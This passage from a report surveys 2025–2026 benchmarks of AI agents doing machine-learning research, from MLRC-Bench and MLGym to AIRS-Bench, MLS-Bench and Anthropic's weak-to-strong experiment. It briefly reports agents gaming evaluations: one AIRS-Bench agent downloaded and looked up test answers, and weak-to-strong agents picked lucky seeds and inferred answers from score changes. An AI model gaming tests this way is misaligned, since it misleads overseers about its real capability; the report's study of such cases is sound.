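Giving GPT-4o ideas that had worked for people did not reliably improve its scores in this scaffold. With human ideas, its score rose from −18.0 to 6.8 on unlearning but fell from 47.5 to 12.3 on rainfall. On meta-learning, it scored −4.9 in all three conditions.

The human ideas look better in a second analysis, which uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* trials covers 5% or more of the gap. If two of eight trials succeed, for example, one trial picked at random has a 25% chance of success, while four have a 79% chance of including at least one success. Supplied ideas raised the success rate over several attempts, and human ideas raised it more than AI-generated ones.

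The two analyses are compatible because one averages scores, while pass@k measures only whether the agent succeeds. Rainfall scores of 47.5 and 12.3 both count as successes under pass@k, so it misses the drop that lowered the average. It does capture the unlearning result's change from failure to success. Good ideas seem to have made GPT-4o more likely to succeed, without raising its scores when it did.

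Zhang and colleagues also tested different ways to divide eight trials among ideas. Trying four ideas twice each, two ideas four times each or one idea eight times made no significant difference. Their explanation is that once an agent has a good idea, further attempts at it soon stop helping. They thought a scaffold that used its results to guide the search might do better, but did not test one.

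### What happened during a trial

As a trial went on, the agents' solutions grew longer and slower. GPT-4o and Claude kept gradually improving their development scores, while the other three models levelled off after a few rounds of changes. All five kept adding code, but their scores didn't rise in proportion. The extra complexity didn't directly lower the final scores, because the software tests the best snapshot rather than the latest, but it used up steps and hours that the agent could have spent on a different approach.

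Zhang and colleagues examined all 56 of Gemini's trials. In 11.5% of steps, the agent called one of its tools incorrectly, often by inventing the name of a setting. It fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met while running code. It was best at fixing out-of-memory errors, although these took it the most steps. It never fixed a runtime error, a category that mostly covers mismatches between the dimensions of two blocks of data. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which errors the agent had fixed, so the figures are approximate.

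The agent also spent very few steps analysing the problem or coming up with ideas. It read the files, moved quickly to writing code, and then alternated between writing and debugging. It rarely undid a change, and some trials ended with time left for improvements.

The low scores on MLRC-Bench in 2025 partly reflect programming ability, because an agent that fails to repair five out of six crashes will score badly on a research competition however good its ideas are. Programming is where models have improved most since then, so newer models might score considerably higher without being any better at inventing methods.

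### Later scores

Almost no new results test that. The version Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS in late 2025 has the same headline result of 9.3%. They had planned to keep adding competitions, and they maintain a public leaderboard. But as of June 2026, a Stanford database of benchmark results still listed only seven tasks and seven agents. The agents' scores match those of the five models and GPT-4o's two runs with supplied ideas. The database ranks the agents by averaging gap closure with percentage gain over the baseline, although the two are on different scales. This ranking puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet second among the five models instead of last.

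The only new scores are for GPT-4o, an old model. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, includes an adapted version of MLRC-Bench. The developer of the adapted version ran GPT-4o on six of the tasks, and the best results were below the baseline on five. GPT-4o scored 2.0 on merging, the same as in the original experiments, but −0.3 on backdoor triggers, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 10.4.

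Differences in the adapted version could explain some of this. It tests whichever method the agent ran last, because saving snapshots proved too complicated, and it uses a newer model to edit the code. The developer doubts that the missing snapshots matter much, since GPT-4o and o3-mini typically submitted their answer right after trying one approach. Agents often failed to get a test score, and when they did get one, it was often for the baseline. The developer suggests that some of the original successes may have been lucky single trials out of eight.

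A best-of-eight score partly measures luck of that kind. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such tests, points out that the best of several attempts and the success rate of a single attempt are useful for different practical questions. Someone who runs an agent once should expect less than the published 9.3%.

Anyone who tests a current model on the adapted version also needs a different baseline. That version omits the rainfall task, which contributed most to Gemini's average, because the data were no longer available when the developer wrote the code. It also leaves unlearning out of the overall average because a person has to submit each solution by hand. On the remaining five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 8.8, while Gemini scored only 3.3.

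The original scores also reflect a weak scaffold, since GPT-4o did far worse on Kaggle contests in MLAB than in AIDE. Zhang and colleagues considered AIDE, but it is designed for solutions in a single file and results in a table, while their tasks involve whole codebases and outputs such as images. They left adapting it to future work, so nobody knows how much more of the gap these five models could have closed with a better scaffold.

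## MLGym: thirteen research tasks and gains from better settings

Two months before MLRC-Bench appeared, Nathani and colleagues, mostly from Meta, released MLGym, an environment where agents do machine-learning work, along with 13 tasks for testing them. Judged by each model's best submission on each task, agents beat the baseline in 55 of 65 cases, far more often than on MLRC-Bench. But the baselines were weak and most of the problems were old. Nathani and colleagues concluded that the agents had usually just found better settings for existing methods.

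### How an agent works in MLGym

MLGym follows the design of OpenAI Gym, a software interface for reinforcement learning. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on Gym's maintained successor, describes Gym as having become the field's de facto standard. In a Gym environment, a program sends an action and gets back an observation. In a video game, the action might be a joystick move and the observation the next screen. In MLGym, the action is a command typed at the command line, and the observation is the text that comes back.

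The agent starts with a description of the task, a guide to the commands and the baseline code. It can use any ordinary command, such as one that runs a training script, and special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. After each command, it sees the output, which file is open and how many steps remain. A trial lasts at most 50 steps, with one command per step. Only the five most recent commands and their outputs stay in view, so an agent can lose track of settings that worked earlier.

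The "validate" command scores the current solution and lets the agent continue, while "submit" scores it and ends the trial. If the agent never submits, the software scores whatever code exists at the end. The agent can read the scoring script but can't change it.

Both commands use the test set, and the agent can validate as often as its step limit allows. MLGym therefore has no held-out test set, so the published scores are probably somewhat higher than the same solutions would get on fresh data.

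MLGym also includes tools for searching the research literature and saving notes. Nathani and colleagues call both tools crucial for beating the state of the art on open-ended problems, but they turned them off for their experiments.

The Gym design makes it possible to train agents as well as test them. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use the final score of each trial as the reward, which makes the agent more likely to repeat the commands that led to high scores. Because MLGym keeps the agent's code separate from the environment's, researchers can swap in another model or training method. The main obstacle is time, because reinforcement learning usually needs many trials, and an average trial takes about half an hour on the game tasks and about four hours on CIFAR-10 and language modelling. Nathani and colleagues did not train an agent this way.

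### The thirteen tasks

Three tasks involve images. In two, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the agent improves a program that sorts small pictures into categories. In the third, it trains a model to write captions for photographs.

Two tasks involve language. In one, the agent adapts BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the other, it trains a small language model to predict the next token of web text. In a data-science task, the agent predicts house prices.

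In the three reinforcement learning tasks, the agent improves the training of a program that finds its way through a maze, drives a car up a steep hill or plays a simple version of the arcade game Breakout. The baselines use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The other four tasks don't require training a model. In three of them, the agent writes a strategy for a classic game: the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes (two players with different preferences try to choose the same venue) or Colonel Blotto (two players divide troops among battlefields). The fourth task uses 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The agent writes the rule a solver uses to pick the next variable to try, and its score is the time the solver takes on 100 problems.

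Nathani and colleagues describe all 13 tasks as open-ended research tasks, and they name language modelling, game theory and SAT as areas that researchers have not fully solved. Most of the tasks from those areas are much easier than the open problems. In the games, the agent can read the code of its opponent, which plays by a simple, partly random rule. Finding a good strategy against it is a programming exercise, and Nathani and colleagues say that these tasks measure code understanding. Better rules for SAT solvers are a research topic, but in this task the agent only has to beat a rule that picks variables at random.

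The language modelling task is the closest to an open problem. Its starter code comes from modded-nanogpt, a public project in which contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The other tasks are standard exercises or older benchmarks that already have well-known methods.

### Levels of research ability

Nathani and colleagues propose six levels of ability for research agents.

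| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 0. Reproduction | Reproduce a published paper, with or without its code |
| 1. Baseline improvement | Improve on a baseline that is below the state of the art |
| 2. State of the art | Achieve state-of-the-art results using only literature from before the best method |
| 3. Novel contribution | Invent a publishable method, such as one that sets new records on several benchmarks |
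| 4. Groundbreaking contribution | Identify key questions and produce work worthy of a best-paper award |
| 5. Long-term research agenda | Pursue its own research programme for weeks, months or years, with breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel or Turing prize |

The 13 tasks test Level 1, although MLGym could be extended to the other levels, according to the project's website. Level 1 covers everything from a slight gain over a poor baseline to a result just short of the state of the art, and an agent can reach it by tuning alone. Matching the top human solution on MLRC-Bench without having seen it would be closer to Level 2.

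### Results from early 2025

Nathani and colleagues ran five models, all now obsolete, four times on each task. They ranked the models by AUP, which measures how close each model comes to the best one across the tasks. For final submissions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest at 1.176, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.135), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.125), Llama 3.1 405B (1.039) and GPT-4o (1.029).

The raw scores show more clearly what the agents achieved. The table gives the best submission by any model and how many of the five models beat the baseline.

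| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best submission | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.894 (Claude) | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 (Claude) | 5 |
| Image captions | Overlap with human captions | 0.279 | 0.294 (Llama) | 1 |
| Sentence inference | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 (Gemini) | 5 |
| Language modelling | Loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 (o1-preview) | 4 |
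| House prices | R² (share of variation explained) | 0.880 | 0.931 (o1-preview) | 5 |
| Maze | Average return | 15.7 | 48.6 (Claude) | 4 |
| Mountain car | Average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 (o1-preview) | 3 |
| Breakout | Average score | 48.8 | 71.4 (Gemini) | 3 |
| 3-SAT | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.7 (GPT-4o) | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Average reward | 2.37 | 2.63 (Gemini) | 5 |
| Battle of the sexes | Average reward | 1.02 | 1.44 (Gemini) | 5 |
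| Colonel Blotto | Average reward | −0.25 | 0.25 (o1-preview) | 5 |

On the language-modelling task, the baseline trains for about 20 minutes on two GPUs and reaches a loss of 4.673. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 107 equally likely ones (e^4.673 ≈ 107). Claude's best submission lowered the loss to 4.476, GPT-4o's to 4.361, Gemini's to 4.166 and o1-preview's to 3.966. The o1-preview result corresponds to about 53 equally likely tokens, half the baseline's number. Llama never produced a valid solution.

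That is a large gain, but it may not have taken much ingenuity. MLGym lets each training command on this task run for 40 minutes, twice as long as the baseline takes, so an agent could lower the loss just by training longer. Nathani and colleagues don't break down the sources of o1-preview's improvement.

Nathani and colleagues examined 220 trials on 11 of the tasks and found that a missing or wrongly formatted submission caused about three quarters of the errors that ended a trial. Some agents submitted as early as the fifth step. Language modelling and the three reinforcement learning tasks had the highest failure rates.

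### How well the evidence supports the tuning finding

Nathani and colleagues' main conclusion, stated in the abstract, is that models can improve on the baselines, "usually by finding better hyperparameters", but don't produce new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures, or substantial improvements. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. The body of the paper contains little direct evidence for this conclusion.

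The closest thing to evidence is a count of the agents' commands. Half were file edits, 1% were searches, and the rest were for viewing files, running code and checking scores. This suggests a cycle of small revisions, but the count can't distinguish tuning from invention, because changing a learning rate and replacing the whole network are both edits. Someone would have to read and classify the final solutions to establish the claim, as later studies of other tests have done.

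The scores support part of this claim. On the sentence-inference task, the best agent raised accuracy from 52.5% to 83.8%. The BERT paper reported about 84% for the smaller BERT model in 2018, so the agent probably reached the usual result by fixing a badly configured baseline. Raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 89% may have required a different network as well as better settings, but textbook networks do at least that well.

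Tuning can't explain all the gains, however. The three games and 3-SAT have no training settings to adjust, so the agents must have improved their scores there by writing better rules. Those rules didn't have to be new, since a competent programmer could beat the baselines with familiar ones. So it seems safer to say that agents invented nothing than that they usually tuned hyperparameters, though neither claim is based on a documented review of the solutions.

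The experiment also gave agents little reason to invent new methods. They had working code, 50 steps, a short memory and no access to papers, and finding good hyperparameters was part of the assignment for the sentence-inference task. Tuning was a sensible strategy under those conditions, so the results are limited evidence of whether the models could have found a new method if tuning had not been enough.

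### Old problems and weak baselines

Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks in MLGym and RE-Bench either fail to represent recent research or cover too few areas. The objection about recent research is largely right for MLGym, where language modelling is the only task whose starter code comes from a current research effort. The objection about coverage applies more to RE-Bench, since MLGym's tasks range from image captioning to game theory. MLGym also lacks top human solutions to compare the agents with.

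MLGym, however, claims to test only Level 1, and old problems are adequate for that. They are also cheap to run and can reveal basic weaknesses. For example, four of the five models failed to submit a captioning solution better than the code they started with, which is useful to know before giving such agents an unsolved problem.

A later test suggests that the choice of tasks matters a lot. *ResearchGym* (2026) builds a similar environment from recent papers, and an agent running GPT-5, a much stronger model than any of the five in MLGym, beat the baseline in only 1 of 15 trials. MLGym's 55 of 65 counts the best of four trials, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the different counting alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

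### Training agents on tasks like these

MLGym has had more influence as a format for training agents. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 invent new MLGym tasks, each with a baseline and scoring script. They got 555 tasks that ran properly from 1,000 proposed topics. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times and beat the baseline at least once on 360 of them. Some of the other 195 may be faulty rather than hard, because the automatic check only confirmed that a task ran and returned a score.

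Cai and colleagues kept about 17,000 of GPT-5's better trials and trained three small Qwen3 models to imitate them. Averaged over three test runs, AUP on MLGym's own tasks rose by 5.7% for the smallest model, 9.1% for the middle one and 5.9% for the largest.

These gains are uncertain. The middle model's AUP rose by 0.08, but the trained version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the three repetitions. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-5's trials with those of an open model, the middle model improved in one repetition, got worse in another and stayed level in the third.

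Training mostly made the models more reliable. Before training, they tended to repeat unhelpful edits until they ran out of steps. Afterwards they tried other approaches, and their most common failure was a badly formatted submission. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also avoided such loops but often finished below the baseline. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of creativity in exploring solutions, but poor tuning could have the same effect. They also report that on a separate test of adjusting a small language model's training script, their trained agents consistently proposed better hyperparameters at the first attempt. They call this creative reasoning, but Nathani and colleagues had contrasted this kind of gain with new ideas.

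Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation teaches an agent to carry out and refine experiments rather than to look for novelty, and they name reinforcement learning as the next step. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) introduces a reinforcement learning environment in which the agent's whole task is to choose settings for language-model experiments. The environment looks up results in a table of finished experiments, which avoids the hours of waiting that slow reinforcement learning in MLGym. But it can only reward an agent for finding good settings among those that people have already tried.

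## How close agents came to human results in 2026

In 2026, agents beat published human results on some machine-learning problems and made almost no progress on others. Nobody appears to have run the year's leading models on the seven MLRC-Bench competitions, so the evidence comes from newer tests. Most of these compare agents with published methods instead of contest winners, and one includes no human result for comparison. AI companies released new models every few months, so several of the best-documented results come from models that already have successors.

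### Published records: AIRS-Bench

The 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench include predicting the properties of molecules, forecasting demand for rides and writing code. When the benchmark came out in February 2026, the first agents to attempt the tasks beat the best published result on four of them.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Meta that did better by searching at large scale. Eight agents work in parallel for about 72 hours, each with its own H200 GPU, and the scaffold stores their solutions in a shared pool. Whenever an agent is free, it gets either an earlier solution to improve, usually one of the best so far, or two solutions to combine. Agents see each solution's score but not the answers used to compute it, and the scaffold picks the final entry using data kept out of the search.

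AIRA_2, which ran on a Gemini 3 model, beat the published result on 11 of the 20 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code of every solution and found problems with five of the 11. In the worst case, the agent had downloaded the answers to a set of finance questions and looked them up.

Four of the six remaining successes involve predicting properties of small molecules. AIRA_2 reduced the error by 29% for how far a molecule's electrons spread out, 26% for free energy, 22% for internal energy and 8% for heat capacity. It also reduced the error of a rideshare forecast by 10%. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.4%, which removed about a third of the errors, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues count it as a 6% improvement.

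These AIRA_2 solutions rely heavily on ensembling. For heat capacity, the agent trained five copies of a known type of network from different random starting points and combined their predictions, which usually lowers the error. If the published records came from single models, part of AIRA_2's lead comes from extra computation rather than a better method.

The count of six also depends on how much reuse of existing models the auditors allowed. They write that every language or coding task on which AIRA_2 beat the record raised some concern, yet they accepted its solution to Winogrande, a language task it solved by adapting an existing language model. On two other language tasks, they objected because the agent had chosen models already trained for a very similar purpose. The count might range from five with a stricter auditor to eight with a more lenient one.

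AIRA_2 came close to the record on several other tasks, though some of those results have the same weakness. On a set of math word problems, it scored 93.7% against a record of 94.2%, but it used a model whose training data probably overlapped with the test.

### Established methods: MLS-Bench

In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues let an agent change only the component under study, such as the training objective. They reject solutions with too many trainable parameters, so an agent can't win by training a larger model. They also fix settings that all methods share, such as the number of passes through the data. The agent has 20 actions, at most three of which can be tests, and must then submit one of the solutions it tested.

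| | Score at first test | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

A method that matches the best result in every setting usually scores 50. The human average is below that because each score belongs to a single method, and different established methods perform best in different settings.

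Every agent had the code of the human methods. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored about 42.6 if it had resubmitted the strongest one unchanged. It scored 36.0, so its attempts to do something new lowered its score on average. Its score was 85% of 42.6, but this doesn't mean it was 85% as good as human researchers.

Across five models and 12 research areas, agents outscored the human methods in six of 60 comparisons. Three of those six were in optimisation and theory, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods scored 41.3. Claude Opus 4.6 was furthest behind in trustworthy learning, which covers topics such as privacy and unlearning, with 27.6 against 45.6 for the human methods.

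With only three tests, agents raised their scores by seven or eight points between the first test and the final submission. But more freedom to experiment did not necessarily help. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide the computing power of two full training runs among up to 20 tests on models of various sizes. Most agents did worse, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Lyu and colleagues blame the agents' poor judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them.

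Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. Giving agents web search, background theory, or explanations from the papers behind the human methods improved their results modestly at best, and agents could improve as much by refining their solutions instead.

Lyu and colleagues also ran ten other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, on a subset of 30 tasks, but tested each only once. None of the 15 models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

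### Rewriting a training algorithm: AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in August 2026 and gave them much more freedom. Each of its ten tasks starts with the code of a research project that trains or modifies a model. The projects cover ten kinds of algorithm, including unlearning, image generation and pruning (removing parameters from a model to make it smaller). The agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm and can measure its progress as often as it likes on a quick substitute for the real test.

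The agent then hands over only its code. Chi and colleagues run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model on a measure that the agent could not use, so no agent could choose between its ideas by checking their final scores. On some tasks, the substitute and final measures draw on the same data, so the final data are not always new to the agent.

On their scale, a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the measure allows scores 1. In the pruning task, for example, the original algorithm leaves a language model with a perplexity of 53.4, about the same uncertainty as a choice among 53 equally likely tokens. The best agents reduced this to 13.0 and scored 0.42. A score of 1 would require a perplexity of 1, which a model could reach only by assigning 100% probability to the correct next token every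 time.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 |

Chi and colleagues ran most of the models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The average score across all 290 attempts was 0.166. In 124 of them, the agent's code did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

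One task raises the averages considerably. The original code used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to solve multi-move puzzles, and the model solved 17% of them. Some agents instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. Five of the 29 combinations of agent model and effort level reached 100%, three of them with Claude Opus 5. Without this task, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205.

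On other tasks, the best agents scored only slightly higher than the original algorithm. A small model trained to write code scored 12.7% on a programming test with the original algorithm and 13.8% with the best agent's version. On competition mathematics, the scores were 43.6% and 44.9%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so differences this small may be noise.

Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the objective it optimises, averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that only adjusted training settings such as run length or learning rate. Agents built on stronger models changed the learning method more often, so the difference doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped.

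No person attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so these scores don't measure how far the agents are from human performance, and Chi and colleagues don't present them that way. Expert researchers would probably also score well below 1, because the top of the scale is often a theoretical limit.

### An open alignment problem

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents competed against people on one research problem. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, which may become harder once the systems are more capable than their supervisors. Wen and colleagues represented this situation with two small language models, a weak teacher with half a billion parameters and a strong student with four billion. In the main task, the student learns from the teacher's labels to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

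The nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while the researchers recovered 23%. Some of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from different ones.

The agents had separate workspaces but posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. Nine agents run without separate directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made slower progress. In earlier trials, agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they started full training runs before checking their assumptions in smaller tests. The main experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

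The agents' methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail recovered between 0.62 and 0.93 of the gap. The best method looks, without using labels, for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make the student's judgements confident and consistent when the two replies swap places. Finally, it combines 16 students trained this way.

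Another method recovered 0.78. It estimated how likely the teacher's label was to be wrong for each example and combined that estimate with the student's initial prediction to produce a corrected label. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and used the trained student to correct them again. A third method recovered 0.75 by training on only half of the examples, mainly those where the teacher's label fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples. A simpler method recovered 0.68 by training first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and then on the full set.

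Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods carried over to two new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They adjusted the settings but did not change the methods. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on that task.

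The only trial on a larger model applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 and brought no clear improvement. Wen and colleagues think the model's initial opinions gave too weak a signal, and that a better way of asking for them might help. They report no larger-model trial of the method that reached 0.97.

**Fairness of the comparison**

The two researchers were tuning published methods, not trying to invent one, while the agents were free to try new methods. The agents also spent 800 hours, far more than the roughly 110 hours two people would work in seven eight-hour days.

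The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set worked more like development data. Some agents picked lucky random seeds or worked out individual answers from changes in the score. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat inflated. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence that the agents had found something useful, and it supports the claim that they outperformed tuned versions of published methods. It is unknown how the agents would compare with people who spent the same effort on new methods.

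### The newest models

Tests from November and December 2026 include much stronger models, but the results differ widely. FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, has 25 open problems, such as training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents get 12 hours, access to H100 GPUs, and collections of papers and datasets. They don't see the criteria for the final score, so they must decide themselves how to measure progress.

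Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score of the five models tested, at 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On every problem, all five fell short of the level the makers define as high performance. Radar Digital doesn't explain what 0 and 1 mean on this scale, so 0.523 doesn't necessarily mean halfway to a human result.

Agents did much better on FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers take 48 published computer-science papers, delete the code for each paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write code that works better than the original. The agent has five hours and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22, according to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

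Agents succeeded far less often on Mini-Frontier-Lab, which Meta and four universities released on December 6. Its 29 tasks cover the work of a laboratory that builds language models, from training a model from scratch to running the finished assistant. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* that Claude Fable 5.2 did best, but met the standard set by human experts in only 3.4% of its attempts. Together, the agents passed in five of 464 attempts.

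The tasks themselves may explain much of this difference. In FrontierCS 2, the agent knows which piece is missing, the surrounding code works, and a published paper has shown that a solution exists. FrontierML agents have to decide what to measure, and many Mini-Frontier-Lab tasks are large jobs in which several things can go wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from another test, InnovationEval.

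### People and agents in the same contest

A live contest could provide the most direct comparison between agents and humans, since everyone works on the same problem at the same time. OpenAI's Parameter Golf came close to this in spring 2026. Entrants had to build the best language model they could fit in 16 megabytes, including the training code, and train it in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Developments Today's *A contest built to test more than models* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions over eight weeks.

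The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244. Entrants reduced this to 1.1228 in the first five days, and the winner eventually reached 1.0565, according to Runpod, a sponsor of the contest. About 60% of the total improvement therefore came in those five days.

The leading entries mostly shared a few techniques, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI for ML Research* (2026). They stored each parameter in six bits to save space, passed the data through the same layers several times, and kept training the model on test text after it had been scored. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* attributes some of the strongest results to careful tuning of existing components.

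People entered the contest with agents as assistants, so the results show what people and agents can do together but not how agents compare with people. OpenAI reproduced every record-setting entry, so the scores are reliable, but it found that agents made it harder to review submissions and decide who deserved credit. Without separate entries from agents working alone, nobody can tell how much of the improvement from 1.2244 to 1.0565 came from the agents.

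### Tasks with a clear score

Agents perform best relative to people when a task has a clear score and the people are skilled professionals working for a limited time. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that, on coding and optimisation tasks, public models usually matched or beat the people METR had tested.

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

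A 27-hour time horizon is measured against competent professional work, which is a lower standard than the published records in AIRS-Bench or MLS-Bench. So a model with that horizon may not be able to do 27 hours of every kind of research.

### Which results can be compared

The table gives the best result on each test that scored agents. Only the last four rows include models that were among the strongest in late 2026.

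| Test | Best system | Budget per attempt | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | AIRA_2 with Gemini 3 | About 72 hours, 8 GPUs | Best published result | Beat it on 6 of 20 tasks after an audit |
| MLS-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 actions, 3 tests | Best established methods | 36.0, against 42.6 |
| AI4AI-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 4 hours, 1 GPU | Original algorithm, at 0.1 | 0.250 |
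| Weak-to-strong | Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 800 hours in total | Published methods tuned by two researchers | 0.97, against 0.23 |
| FrontierML | Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 hours | Makers' high-performance level | 0.523 on average, level reached on no task |
| FrontierCS 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 hours | Code from the original paper | Beat it on 28 of 48 tasks |
| Mini-Frontier-Lab | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 GPUs | Human experts' standard | Met it in 3.4% of attempts |
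| METR's time horizon | Best public models | Varies | Time a skilled person needs | Up to 27 hours |

Scores are directly comparable only within a test. Matching existing methods earns about half of the full score on MLS-Bench but only a tenth on AI4AI-Bench, so Claude Opus 4.6's 36.0 on MLS-Bench and Opus 5's 0.250 on AI4AI-Bench don't show that the older model did better.

AIRS-Bench and FrontierCS 2 are the most comparable tests because both count the tasks on which an agent beat published work. Agents did so on 30% of tasks in AIRS-Bench and 58% in FrontierCS 2. FrontierCS 2 used a newer model, but the difference can't be read as a year's progress because the tasks also differ. Those in FrontierCS 2 cover computer science more broadly and require only one missing piece of a working program, while those in AIRS-Bench require a complete solution.

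In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the best human methods on MLS-Bench but far surpassed the researchers' result on the weak-to-strong problem. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the conditions. On the weak-to-strong problem, nine agents shared their findings over 800 hours, had unlimited access to scores and were compared against a weaker reference. On MLS-Bench, a single agent had three tests and had to produce a method that worked in several settings.

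## Tuning, recombining and inventing: what agents' solutions consist of

A score doesn't show how an agent achieved it. Nathani and colleagues concluded that agents on MLGym mostly tuned settings, but they did not classify the solutions.

Three studies from the second half of 2026 examined what agents built, and all three found that agents mostly reuse known techniques. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted finished solutions by type. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' designs with published human ones. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) classified the experiments that agents ran while improving recommender systems. But the studies define "new" differently, and none of them classified human competitors' solutions in the same way as agents' solutions.

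### Four kinds of gain

Tuning means changing settings, such as the learning rate or model size, without changing the algorithm. Ensembling means combining several models' predictions, for example by averaging them. It usually reduces errors because the models make different mistakes, and it works on almost any problem without requiring insight into it. Recombination means putting established techniques together in one solution without a new core idea. A new method has a core idea that goes beyond the established approaches to the task.

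Many solutions involve more than one of tuning, recombining and inventing, so whoever classifies them has to decide which matters most. The three can also be hard to tell apart.

Reweighting the loss, the measure of error that a model learns to reduce during training, can count as tuning, recombination or possibly invention. Suppose a medical classifier keeps missing a rare disease, so an agent makes those mistakes count three times as much as others. If the baseline already had such a weight and the agent only raised it from 2 to 3, this is tuning. If the agent added the weight itself, it changed the algorithm, but weighting rare cases more heavily is a standard remedy, so the result is recombination. The best method in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment also reweighted training examples, but according to whether a pattern in the student model's internal activity agreed with the teacher's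 label. Its core idea was how to choose the weights, which makes it a candidate for a new method.

Li and colleagues classify standard changes to a loss function under training signals and data, separately from changes to the algorithm, but Tian and colleagues count them as algorithmic innovations, even if the new loss comes from a textbook.

Moving a published network to a new task can be a new method or a familiar one, depending on what others have already done. Researchers have long applied image classifiers to sound by turning recordings into pictures of their frequencies, so an agent that does this today is recombining known techniques. The first person to do it had a better claim to a new method. Li and colleagues count a transfer between fields as new only if the technique isn't standard in the field it moves to. One of their examples is using a logic solver on a problem normally tackled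 with gradients, the calculations that guide ordinary training.

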